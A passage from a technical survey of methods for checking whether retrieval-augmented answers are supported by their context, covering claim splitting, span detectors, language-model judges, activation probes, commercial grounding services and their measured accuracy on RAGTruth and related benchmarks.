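where each capital letter on the right is the total weight of one kind of claim: *G* for grounded, *U* for ungrounded, *X* for contradicted and *K* for "complementary" claims, which add a second perspective without conflicting with the first. The constant *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is meant to penalise contradictions. Yet any value below 1 makes a contradicted claim cost less than one the evidence doesn't mention. With equal weights and *ρ* = 0.5, two grounded claims and one ungrounded claim score 0.67, while two grounded claims and one contradicted claim score 0.80. With equal weights, *ρ* = 1 and no complementary claims, the formula gives the same result as RAGAS.

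Claim splitting can handle facts spread over several passages, but only if the checker is given those passages together. The RAGAS prompt includes the whole context. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a study of how to evaluate answers based on text, images, audio and video, had to check each statement against one document at a time because the documents were too long to combine. A statement that needs two documents then fails the check, as in the entailment example.

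Yu and colleagues use both approaches in turn. Their example is a set of four rules for a software trial:

- Only the free-trial plan is eligible for an extension.
- Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
- The trial lasts 14 days.
- Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The answer includes the claim that verified new users can get a one-time seven-day extension of the free trial. In the first stage, a language model checks the claim against overlapping chunks of two rules each. No chunk contains all three rules the claim needs, so the result is "not in context". In the second stage, the model reads all four rules and corrects the label to "entailed".

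The first stage is still useful because, as Yu and colleagues argue, a model that reads a long context all at once may overlook a subtle contradiction. The same answer also claimed that verification is not required, which two of the three chunks contradict. However, checking five claims against three chunks requires 15 judgements in the first stage and five more in the second, whereas RAGAS checks all the claims in one call.

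All these methods depend on how well the first model splits the answer into claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "he was born in 1972" must become "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1972". Yu and colleagues also tell the model to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", since losing one changes what the context has to support. If the splitter dropped "many" from "many job sites prohibit bots", the checker would reject "job sites prohibit bots", which the answer never claimed.

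The RAGAS framework also includes two scores that do not measure support. *Answer relevance* measures whether the answer addresses the question. A model writes several questions that the answer might fit, and the score is their average cosine similarity to the original question. For "Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*", it would probably write "Who directed *Parasite*?", which is less similar to the original question than a question about a birth date would be. But the prompt contains only the answer, so a bare "1969" could just as easily produce a question about the first Moon landing.

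*Context relevance* is the share of sentences in the context that a model picks out as useful for answering the question. It measures how focused the context is, not whether it is sufficient. Adding eight unrelated sentences to passages 1 and 2 would lower the score to 0.2, although the context would still contain everything the reader needs.

### Trained span detectors

A span detector marks which words in an answer are unsupported. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) builds on ModernBERT, a model that processes text but does not generate it. ModernBERT takes the context, question and answer as one input and gives each token in the answer a probability of being unsupported. The program then joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into a span and highlights it.

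The model trains on *RAGTruth*, a set of answers in which people marked each unsupported passage. In one answer, the third quartile "splits the highest 75% of the data", while the source has the lowest 75% or the highest 25%. The annotators marked only the words "highest 75%". Each answer token is labeled 1 if it lies in a marked passage and 0 otherwise, and the model learns to predict these labels. Tokens in the context and question are unlabeled.

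Given passages 1 and 3 and the sentence "Bong Joon-ho, who directed *Parasite*, was born in 1969", a good span detector would mark only "1969", or perhaps "was born in 1969". The detector processes all the passages together, so it could in principle combine passages 1 and 2 when both are present. It doesn't show which passage supports the unmarked words. It also doesn't distinguish contradictions from baseless additions, because Kovács and Recski merged the dataset's categories into one.

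Span detectors are small and fast. The two versions of LettuceDetect have 150 million and 396 million parameters, and Kovács and Recski report that the detector processes 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports 53 milliseconds per answer for the smaller version and 81 for the larger. The original release accepts up to 4,096 tokens, half of ModernBERT's limit.

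The main drawback of trained detectors is that they need labelled data. A detector trained on *RAGTruth* learns its annotators' rules, including how strictly they treat details that are true but missing from the context. Such annotations often don't exist for other languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) instead uses a language model to write wrong answers with the errors already labelled, then trains a detector on them. This added Danish and Icelandic to the languages that LettuceDetect covers. Deliberate errors may differ from those generators make by accident, as Sinha found with swapped answers.

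### Asking a language model

Developers can also ask a language model whether the context supports the answer. The model needs no extra training and can combine facts from several passages. It can also explain its verdict, though writing the explanation makes it slower.

Es and colleagues tried asking the judge for a score from 0 to 10, as a comparison for their claim-splitting method. Whole-number scores often can't separate two similar answers, so the researchers had to break ties at random. Bouke asked a 14-billion-parameter model about one sentence at a time and used the probability it assigned to "supported" as the score. This gives a finely graded score without generating any text, but it still took about 20 trillion arithmetic operations per sentence, because the judge is large and has to process the context again each time.

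A judge model can also draw on facts it learned in training. If it learned that Bong was born in 1969, it may accept that year as supported by passages 1 and 3, even though neither contains it. Prompts therefore usually include an instruction to rely only on the context. For instance, Es and colleagues told their 0-to-10 judge to penalise any claim that "cannot be deduced from context".

The wording of the prompt can matter a great deal. Rathmayr and colleagues used the same template to ask four models whether any part of an answer was unsupported, and one did worse than chance. Hosted models can also change without notice, so a threshold that suits one version of a judge may not suit the next. Vectara, which sells RAG services and a competing classifier, reports in *HHEM 2.1* that it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges with a published prompt and found precision and recall nearly the reverse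 of earlier published results. It suspects model updates caused the difference.

Combining a judge with claim splitting, as RAGAS does, is slower still. According to Vectara, RAGAS with GPT-4 could take up to 35 seconds on a context of 4,096 tokens, while Vectara's own classifier took 0.6 seconds. These are a vendor's figures for an old version of GPT-4, but the gap is large enough to explain why many live systems use small classifiers.

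### Reading a model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for every token. Several detectors check these activations for signs that the generator drew on knowledge from its training instead of the retrieved context.

*ReDeEP* (2024) separates the generator's "copying heads", attention components that carry over information from the context, from its "knowledge" feed-forward layers, which add information stored during training. In unsupported answers, the copying heads captured the context less accurately, and the knowledge layers added more, than when the model knew the true answer. *ReDeEP* turns these two quantities into a score. A developer first has to find the right heads and layers, and the best choice differs between models and datasets, according to *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025).

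Yeh and colleagues avoid that search by measuring two things for each token in the answer:

- *Use of the context.* The model predicts the token once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones. If the two sets of predictions differ greatly, the context mattered.
- *Use of memory.* Each layer's activations can be converted into an early prediction of the token. If the final choice becomes probable only in the late layers, the model is assumed to have added more knowledge of its own.

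The token's score is half the memory measure minus half the context measure, and the answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. Suppose the generator is given passages 1 and 3 and learned in training that Bong was born in 1969. Replacing the passages with random documents would barely change its prediction of "1969", so the context measure would be low and the token would look suspicious.

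An answer can rely on the context without being supported by it. The generator might copy "2019" from passage 3 and give it as Bong's birth year. That token would be much less likely with random documents, so the context measure would be high even though the claim is unsupported. Yeh and colleagues assume that the retrieved documents are correct and sufficient, which rules out this situation. They did test the method after deleting up to 30% of the sentences in the documents, and it remained effective for three of the four models.

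They also checked that the measures behave as expected. For example, the context measure is higher for answers written with documents than without them. The measures must pass these tests if they measure what their names suggest, but passing doesn't prove that they do.

Rathmayr and colleagues describe a different approach. They give the finished answer to a separate language model, the *observer*, and train a simple classifier on the observer's activations. The observer reads the context, the question and the answer in one pass and writes nothing. Four steps then turn its activations into a probability:

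1. Take the activations at one layer near the middle of the stack and average them over the answer's tokens. This gives a vector of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer.
2. Put each number on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation in the training data.
3. Reduce the vector to 512 numbers by projecting it onto the directions in which the training examples vary most.
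4. Apply logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the answer is unsupported.

The average leaves out the context's tokens because these are the same whether the answer is sound or not. Averaging over the whole answer worked better than using a single token in all 28 combinations of observer and layer the researchers tried, and a middle layer worked better than the last. The classifier uses a projection because the training set has only 15,090 answers, all from *RAGTruth*. Without it, the classifier had up to 5,120 weights to fit, so it nearly memorised the training answers and did worse on new ones. Stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights small, solved the problem equally well.

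The four steps amount to one multiplication of vectors and take less than half a millisecond. Nearly all the time is spent on the observer's single pass, which took 60 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 198 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter one.

The observer needs only the generator's text, so the generator can be any model, including one available only through a paid service. Yeh and colleagues tested their LUMINA scores with a separate model before Rathmayr and colleagues did, including on answers from GPT-4. Rathmayr and colleagues nonetheless present this independence as new and state that earlier methods, including LUMINA, read the generator's own activations. Their paper adds a trained classifier on the observer's activations.

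The classifier separated supported answers from unsupported ones far better than the same observer did when asked directly whether an answer was supported, but the researchers tried only one prompt. *Knowing Before Answering* found a similar gap in judging whether the retrieved context was sufficient.

The classifier outputs one probability for the whole answer and doesn't show which words are unsupported. It works only with the observer, layer and numerical precision used in training. If the input exceeds 4,096 tokens, the program cuts text from the end, where the answer is, so a long enough context would remove the answer entirely. Because a detector that scores whole answers and one that scores single tokens detect different things, Rathmayr and colleagues also average the probability with LettuceDetect's highest token score, giving the two almost equal weight, but this still produces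 one score for the whole answer.

### Comparing the answer with and without its context

Half of the LUMINA score comes from changing the documents and watching the predictions. A simpler test uses only this idea and needs no access to activations. Bouke has a language model, the scorer, calculate how probable each sentence of a finished answer is with the context and without it. The score is

gap = average over tokens of [log *p*(token | context) − log *p*(token | no context)]

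A supported sentence should become much less probable when the context is removed. Suppose the average log probability of a sentence's tokens is −0.4 with the context and −1.6 without it. The gap is 1.2, so the context makes each token about 3.3 times as probable on average. For an unsupported sentence, the two values might be −1.5 and −1.6, a gap of 0.1. The detector flags sentences with small gaps.

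With passages 1 and 3, "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969" would probably get a middling score. Passage 1 contains the name, so the context makes the name's tokens more probable, but it doesn't make the year more probable. Averaging over the sentence partly hides this one unsupported token. Bouke warns more generally that an unsupported sentence on the context's topic can go undetected because the context still changes its token probabilities.

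The opposite error occurs when the scorer has already memorized the fact. Passages 1 and 2 fully support the sentence, but a scorer that has memorized Bong's birth year assigns it a high probability even without them. The small gap then makes the sentence look unsupported. Bouke found the method weakest on a benchmark of short factual answers, where this error is most likely. A scorer with less knowledge of the subject could therefore be the better choice.

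Removing one part of the context at a time can also suggest where the support comes from. Bouke divides the context into five chunks, scores the answer with each chunk removed in turn, and returns the chunk whose removal lowers a sentence's probability most. Annotators judged that chunk at least partly supportive for 82.5% of 120 supported sentences. But removing a chunk changes little if another chunk contains the same fact, and it may also change little if the support is split over several chunks. The version that removes the whole context avoids both problems but can't identify which passage supports the answer.

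The basic test needs two passes through the scorer, and labelled data only to choose a threshold. Removing chunks raises the total to seven passes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, the basic test takes about 430 billion operations per sentence, one forty-seventh of what Bouke's language-model judge needed. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, needed about 720 billion operations but was more accurate, so the basic test isn't the obvious choice even when compute is limited.

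### Grounding checks as a service

Several companies sell grounding checks that return a score and let the developer choose the threshold. Vectara's is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). According to Kolena's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) Score*, Vectara started with an entailment model and trained it further on summaries. In one of Vectara's examples, which closely resembles the unsupported "1969", the source describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* without mentioning its director, and the summary correctly names Richard Linklater as the director. The first open version of HHEM gave the summary 0.98 out of 1, and version 2.1 gave it 0.26.

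The current service, described in Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation*, supports 11 languages. Its score is meant to indicate a probability, so 0.95 should mean a 95% chance that the text contains nothing inconsistent with the search results. Vectara suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold. If the probabilities are accurate, that threshold accepts some answers with almost a 50% chance of containing an inconsistency, so a cautious developer would set it higher.

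AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores in Amazon's check. The grounding score compares the answer with the source, and the relevance score compares the answer with the question. Relevance here means answer relevance, as in RAGAS, not whether the passages are about the question. Suppose the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London" gets a low relevance score. With passages 1 and 3, "Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*" should likewise get a low relevance score.

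Developers can set each threshold from 0 to 0.99, and Amazon's service either blocks an answer that scores below it or just reports the result. The service evaluates all the sources in a request together, so an answer that needs two passages should not fail merely because they are separate. If the system streams its answer word by word, a user may read an irrelevant answer before the service marks it.

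Amazon also offers two levels of strictness. The "Classic" tier lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. The "Standard" tier accepts answers that involve reasoning. "The director of *Parasite* was born in 1969" requires a small inference from passages 1 and 2, so the two tiers might score it differently. Classic is the default, and AWS advises developers to retest their thresholds if they switch tiers.

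Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a service with a fast mode, which returns a yes or no, and a reasoning mode, which explains what is wrong with each unsupported part. Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a guide to a preview version of the service, says that the reasoning mode is slower and costs extra, and that GPT-4 Turbo is the only GPT model developers can connect to run it. Developers can specify whether the text is a summary or an answer and whether its subject is medical. Microsoft has optimised the service only for English. Developers still have to test such services on their own data to learn which errors the services miss.

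Microsoft's service can also rewrite unsupported text. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the generator answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." The number now matches the source, but the correction omits the date, so the user can't tell that the rate may have changed since then.

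## How accurate are grounding classifiers?

Most published accuracy figures for grounding classifiers come from one dataset, *RAGTruth*, which contains answers that models wrote in 2023. The best detectors reach an AUROC of about 0.9 on it, but they do worse when tested only on a strong model's answers. Unsupported text is rarer in those answers, so most of what even a good detector flags can be false alarms.

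### What *RAGTruth* contains

Niu and colleagues gave each of 2,965 inputs to six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2), which produced 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages for each, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from a structured record and a few customer reviews.

The annotators found unsupported text in 43.1% of the responses overall, 29.1% of the question-answering responses and 68.6% of the restaurant descriptions. For question answering, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B.

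Researchers still use the dataset because little has replaced it. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG benchmark, to its authors' knowledge, with human labels detailed enough to test detectors word by word. Its error rates are out of date, though, and a detector's accuracy on it may not carry over to the output of current models. A better model's remaining errors may be subtler, and the detectors that Niu and colleagues tested caught a smaller share of the subtle errors than of the evident ones. The dataset is also public and older than many of the language models now used as detectors, so some of them may have been trained on it.

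*LEMON* (2026) extends *RAGTruth* to three newer open models, Mistral Nemo 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Its labels for these models came from a language model, whose main error was flagging text that the source supported. Such labels may be good enough to train a detector, but they are less suitable for testing its accuracy.

### How reliable are the labels?

Two annotators independently labelled each *RAGTruth* response. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% of the time on the exact words. A third person reviewed the larger disagreements.

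Two annotators can agree and both miss an error. The company Blue Guardrails re-annotated 408 of the test responses to make RAGTruth++, and the number of unsupported spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled 2,675 test responses to make RAGTruth-Enhance. Two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 responses where a language model disagreed with the original labels, and found unsupported text in 676 that the original annotators had left unmarked. The share of unsupported responses rose by a factor of 1.68, from about 35% to about 59%.

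Some of the new labels mark plain mistakes. In one source, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew), but the summary gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". Other labels depend on how strictly one reads. One summary called Turkey a "common route" to Syria, while the source said only that it was the easiest place to enter from.

RAGTruth-Enhance is probably too strict. The reviewers saw only the responses that the language model had flagged, apart from a spot check of 70 others. The paper gives the same figure, 1,546, for the flagged responses and for those whose labels changed, which suggests that the reviewers rarely agreed with the original annotators. The reviewers also built *RT4CHART*, one of the detectors they tested on the new labels. The original labels almost certainly miss many errors, but the 59% figure may be too high.

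Some detectors look less accurate than they are because annotators missed errors in the test data. When Niu and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, it caught 97.9% of the responses labelled as unsupported, but only 46.9% of its flags matched the labels. These figures imply that it also flagged nearly 60% of the responses labelled as supported. Some of those responses probably did contain errors that the annotators had overlooked.

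Missing labels make other detectors look better. LettuceDetect, the span detector, was trained on *RAGTruth*'s incomplete annotations. On RAGTruth-Enhance, 90.7% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 54.5% of the unsupported responses. On RAGTruth++, it caught 23.3%. On the same two datasets, Vectara's commercial classifier caught 60.8% and 26.9%, while *RT4CHART*, which checks an answer claim by claim, caught 92.0% and 71.8%. RT4CHART also raised more false alarms, flagging roughly 37% of the supported responses in RAGTruth-Enhance.

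Careful human labelling is hard, even for trained annotators. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark of questions with contexts of up to 94,000 characters. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels per sentence.

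They also measured what happens when a language model supplies the test labels instead. Their measure was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A judge model whose prompt included three worked examples scored 0.692 against human labels. It scored 0.929 against labels that appear to come from the same model without the examples, so most of that higher score probably reflects the model's consistency with itself rather than its accuracy.

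### Trained and untrained detectors on *RAGTruth*

Rathmayr and colleagues compared several detectors on *RAGTruth*'s 2,700 test responses. The original labels mark 34.9% of these responses as unsupported. Their own method, the probe, is a simple classifier that reads the activations of a separate language model. The last column gives F1 when each detector flags everything it scores above 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
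|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted as a judge | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| MiniCheck, a fact-checking model | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B, averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

The four models tested as judges had AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728. Ranking the responses by length alone would score 0.664, about the same as MiniCheck.

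LettuceDetect and the probes had an advantage over MiniCheck and the judges because they were trained on *RAGTruth*'s training set, which has the same six generators and labelling rules as its test set. Sharing generators seems to have mattered little. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one generator from the training data, the probe's AUROC on that generator's responses changed by no more than about 0.02. An advantage from the labelling rules is harder to rule out, as the researchers acknowledge, because the rules were the same in training and testing.

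They also used the test results to choose how heavily to weight the two scores in the combined detector. Its AUROC of 0.924 is the best of eight pairings on a test set on which they had scored about 944 configurations. Weighting the scores equally barely changes AUROC (0.9236 instead of 0.9240) but lowers F1 from 0.820 to 0.804.

Mixing the six generators inflates the results more. Mistral 7B's responses were unsupported 55.8% of the time and GPT-4's 9.3% of the time, so a detector can raise its score by picking up any difference between a weak model's writing and a strong one's. Scoring each generator separately and averaging the results gives 0.896 for the combined detector and 0.857 for the best probe. On GPT-4's responses alone, the scores are 0.872 and 0.811. These figures are imprecise because only 42 of GPT-4's responses were unsupported, but they are the closest in this comparison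 to what a user of a good model might see.

### Do similarity scores fail in principle?

Sinha tested a score that combines similarity, entailment and word matching, with thresholds set to catch about 95% of unsupported answers. When the unsupported answers came from other questions, the score wrongly flagged none of the supported answers. When language models had written the errors, it wrongly flagged 100% of the supported answers in HaluEval, 88% in *RAGTruth* and 50% in WikiBio, a set of biographies by GPT-3.

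Flagging answers at random until 95% of the unsupported ones were caught would also flag 95% of the supported ones. At that threshold, the combined score was only slightly better than chance on RAGTruth and slightly worse than chance on HaluEval, where about 5% of the wrong answers received less suspicious scores than every right answer.

GPT-4o-mini, asked whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its source, wrongly flagged only 7% of the supported answers. But it caught just 67% of the unsupported ones, so its false-alarm rate can't be compared directly with that of the similarity score, which was set to catch more. Sinha estimates that if the similarity score's threshold were loosened to catch 67% as well, it would still flag about 78% of supported answers, so GPT-4o-mini does better on HaluEval even at the same catch rate.

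Sinha concludes that embeddings "simply cannot access" the difference between supported and unsupported answers. The evidence for this broader claim is much weaker. Two of the rival methods were approximations, which the paper labels "style". The stand-in for *ReDeEP* compared patterns of attention but did not reproduce the original's measure of stored knowledge. The stand-in for an ensemble of entailment models caught 93% of the unsupported answers, with a false alarm rate of 57%. This is far better than chance, although the false alarm rate is too high for most products.

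The samples were also small. The *RAGTruth* figure comes from 65 supported answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%. About 92% of the WikiBio texts contain errors, which leaves only about 19 supported ones. Sinha ran the judge only on HaluEval. The generators range from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The argument that better models make errors that embeddings cannot detect is based on comparing GPT-3's biographies with ChatGPT's answers to questions, which differ in task as well as in model.

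HaluEval is also an odd choice for showing how natural errors behave. Its makers prompted GPT-3.5 to write the wrong answers, as Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, though Sinha treats them as real errors. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on labelled examples, and it detected these answers with an F1 of 0.996. They also plotted an entailment model's embeddings of the same data, using labelled examples to fit the plot, and the right and wrong answers formed separate groups. So the embeddings contain information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but reducing them to one number, the distance to the nearest passage, discards it.

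The probes support the same conclusion. Each averages a language model's activations into one vector, much as an embedding does, and they scored 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions without training on that dataset. They have the advantage of processing the context and the answer together, whereas an embedding search makes the two vectors separately. Sinha's results are a good reason not to rely on similarity alone, but they don't show that a detector has to write out its reasoning, or that vectors can't represent whether an answer has support.

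### Why do judges do well in one study and badly in another?

GPT-4o-mini did well as a judge in Sinha's test, while the judges in the probe study did little better than chance. The difference in data may not explain this gap, even though HaluEval's contexts are short and its errors deliberate. *RAGTruth* was no harder than HaluEval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues ran on both datasets with the same prompt. Their figures imply that it caught 87% of the unsupported answers in HaluEval with 24% false alarms, and 86% in *RAGTruth*'s question-answering part with 20% false alarms.

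The size of the judge explains more. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported texts that a detector catches and the share of supported texts that it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. With one prompt on *RAGTruth*'s summaries, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 67.6%, the 72-billion-parameter version scored 81.3%, and GPT-4o scored 85.1%. The judges in the probe study had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

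The prompt also affects how well a model performs. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 67.4% over four datasets with one published prompt and 75.3% with another. Rathmayr and colleagues used a single, untuned prompt, and they describe their judge figures as lower bounds on what prompting could achieve. Their smallest judge had an F1 of only 0.239 because it almost never replied that an answer was unsupported.

The judges in the probe study also had to assess a whole response at once, and *RAGTruth*'s responses average 131 words. Bouke asked a 14-billion-parameter judge about one sentence at a time and got an AUROC of 0.853 on *RAGTruth*, compared with 0.728 for the probe study's judge of the same size. MiniCheck scored 0.831 when it checked single sentences against the full context, compared with 0.663 on whole responses. The two studies used different samples, and ranking sentences is a different task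 from ranking responses, so the whole gap can't be attributed to checking one sentence at a time. Still, MiniCheck was designed to check individual claims, so testing it on whole responses probably underestimates its accuracy.

Large judges don't seem to need summaries split into claims. Tamber and colleagues found that splitting raised the average score of a small version of MiniCheck from 62.5% to 68.8%. GPT-4o did better on whole summaries, averaging up to 77.4% compared with 73.0% on separate claims, though the prompts were different.

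### How often is a flag right?

Suppose a detector catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If *u* is the share of answers that are unsupported, the share of its flags that are correct is

precision = 0.8*u* / (0.8*u* + 0.1(1 − *u*))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 answers. Its first and last rows use the lowest and highest rates among the six generators on *RAGTruth*'s questions.

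| Share unsupported | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (GPT-4) | 35 | 96 | 27% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 35% | 280 | 65 | 81% |
| 51.2% (Llama 2 7B) | 410 | 49 | 89% |

The same detector's flags are correct 81% of the time when 35% of answers are unsupported, as in *RAGTruth*'s test set, but only 47% of the time when 10% are unsupported.

This effect can mislead researchers who compare F1 scores across datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 fell from 0.825 on HaluEval to 0.617 on *RAGTruth*'s questions, though its recall and false alarm rate barely changed. Half of HaluEval's answers are unsupported, compared with about 18% of the *RAGTruth* answers in the test, and that difference accounts for the whole drop. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues take the generally lower scores on *RAGTruth* as a sign that natural errors are harder to detect than deliberate ones.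 Their trained detector did perform worse there. It caught 99% of HaluEval's errors with almost no false alarms, but only 70% of *RAGTruth*'s, with about 9% false alarms, probably because it had learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes when told to give wrong answers.

Rathmayr and colleagues found a similar drop within *RAGTruth*. Their probe's F1 was 0.763 over all six generators but only 0.404 to 0.405 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose responses were unsupported about 10% of the time. A probe with an F1 of 0.40 could, for instance, catch 60% of unsupported responses and be correct in 30% of its flags. The lower rate of unsupported responses explains most of the drop. If the probe catches about 80% of unsupported responses overall, that lower rate alone would reduce its F1 to about 0.5. The rest of the drop comes from the probe ranking these two models' responses less accurately. Averaging the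 probe's output with LettuceDetect's raised F1 on these two models to between 0.563 and 0.579.

The probe's scores also can't be read as probabilities at these rates. They were reasonably accurate probabilities over the whole test set, but when only a tenth of the answers contain an error, a score of 0.5 no longer means an even chance of an error. The researchers advise developers whose error rates differ from *RAGTruth*'s to choose their own threshold.

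With a higher threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. If a generator goes beyond its context in 2% of answers and a detector catches 80% of them, the detector's false alarm rate must be below about 1.6% for at least half its flags to be correct. No detector described here comes close to this performance on natural errors.

### Newer generators and harder cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on summaries by ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used passages for which five popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of only 58%, so the detectors of the time were little help in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful. The figure doesn't describe ordinary use, because choosing passages this way favours summaries that at least one detector gets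 wrong.

Human annotators also found these cases hard. Most of the 11 were specialists in this kind of error, but when they worked alone in the first round, their agreement was in places no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.748 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly faulty. It was 0.58 when they also had to separate out questionable cases. Bao and colleagues added a "benign" label for details that the source lacks but that a reader would accept from general knowledge. The answer "1969" in the *Parasite* example might well qualify. Some apparent detector errors on such cases are disagreements over what should count as an error.

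Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, repeated the test without the benign and questionable cases. The best detector, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 68.8%. When they also gave it up to nine other summaries of the same article, with the human annotators' marks and notes, its score rose to 84.0%. It caught 81% of the clearly faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent ones, slightly worse than the hypothetical detector in the table above. The method suits a leaderboard, where many models summarise the same articles and people need to annotate each article only once, but a live system has no annotated answers to the question a user has just asked.

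Leaderboards depend on these classifiers. Vectara has ranked more than 130 models by how often its open classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, flags their summaries. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, this classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 65.8% on whole summaries. Vectara later replaced the leaderboard's articles because the leading models' scores had clustered together. When models differ by only a point or two, the classifier's mistakes can determine how they rank.

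### Other material, longer contexts and other languages

Detectors trained on *RAGTruth* perform unevenly on other data. The probes that did well on HaluEval's questions scored 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. The dialogue scores may be lower because *RAGTruth* contains no dialogue, but it does contain summaries, so the same explanation doesn't apply to the summary scores.

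Untrained checks can also transfer badly. In Bouke's tests, MiniCheck's AUROC fell from 0.831 on *RAGTruth* to 0.788 on meeting summaries and 0.647 on RAGBench, a collection of factual questions mostly about biomedical research. The 14-billion-parameter judge scored 0.853, 0.881 and 0.714 on the same three datasets. RAGBench also had the longest contexts, and Bouke had to truncate about a quarter of them, so the detectors sometimes lacked the necessary evidence.

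*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) tested detectors on answers from coding agents, where the evidence is program code and the output of software tools. Four well-known classifiers had a precision of 0.50 to 0.53. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, the same as if it had flagged every answer and half of them were unsupported. Its F1 of 0.67 was still higher than that of the other three. A 2-billion-parameter detector trained on this kind of material had an F1 of 0.835, so training examples from the right setting helped more than a larger model did.

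Long contexts are a more common problem. On TRIVIA+, every detector did worse when the context exceeded 5,000 characters. The Claude judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. Some of this drop could reflect a different share of unsupported answers among the long cases. Five thousand characters is only two or three pages, and a system that puts 20 chunks of 800 tokens into its prompt would have a context more than ten times as long. *ReDeEP* could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because their contexts were too long.

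Testing on *RAGTruth* can't reveal this weakness, because its longest test input fills only about two thirds of the 4,096 tokens that the probes accept. There is little published evidence on longer prompts, so the best that developers who use them can do is label a few hundred of their own system's answers.

There is even less evidence for languages other than English. Rathmayr, Yu, Bouke and their colleagues all tested only on English text. The Danish and Icelandic versions of LettuceDetect were trained on deliberate errors, and the HaluEval results suggest that these are a poor guide to natural errors.

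## What does a grounding check miss even when its verdict is right?

Even a perfect grounding classifier would show only whether the context supports the answer. A supported answer can still mislead the person who asked, and the classifier would reject a good answer that the context doesn't support.

### Supported answers to the wrong question

Most grounding checks compare the answer with the context and do not use the question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool that writes answers from retrieved documents. They asked it to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about moral *turpitude*, an unrelated legal term. An accurate summary of that source would pass a grounding check even though it defined the wrong term.

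An answer can also pass by containing very little. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google benchmark that guards against this by judging each response in two stages. Each of its 1,719 prompts consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. Language models first judge whether the response meets the request. For example, if a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, the judges should disqualify "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." They then judge whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A response counts as accurate only if it passes both stages.

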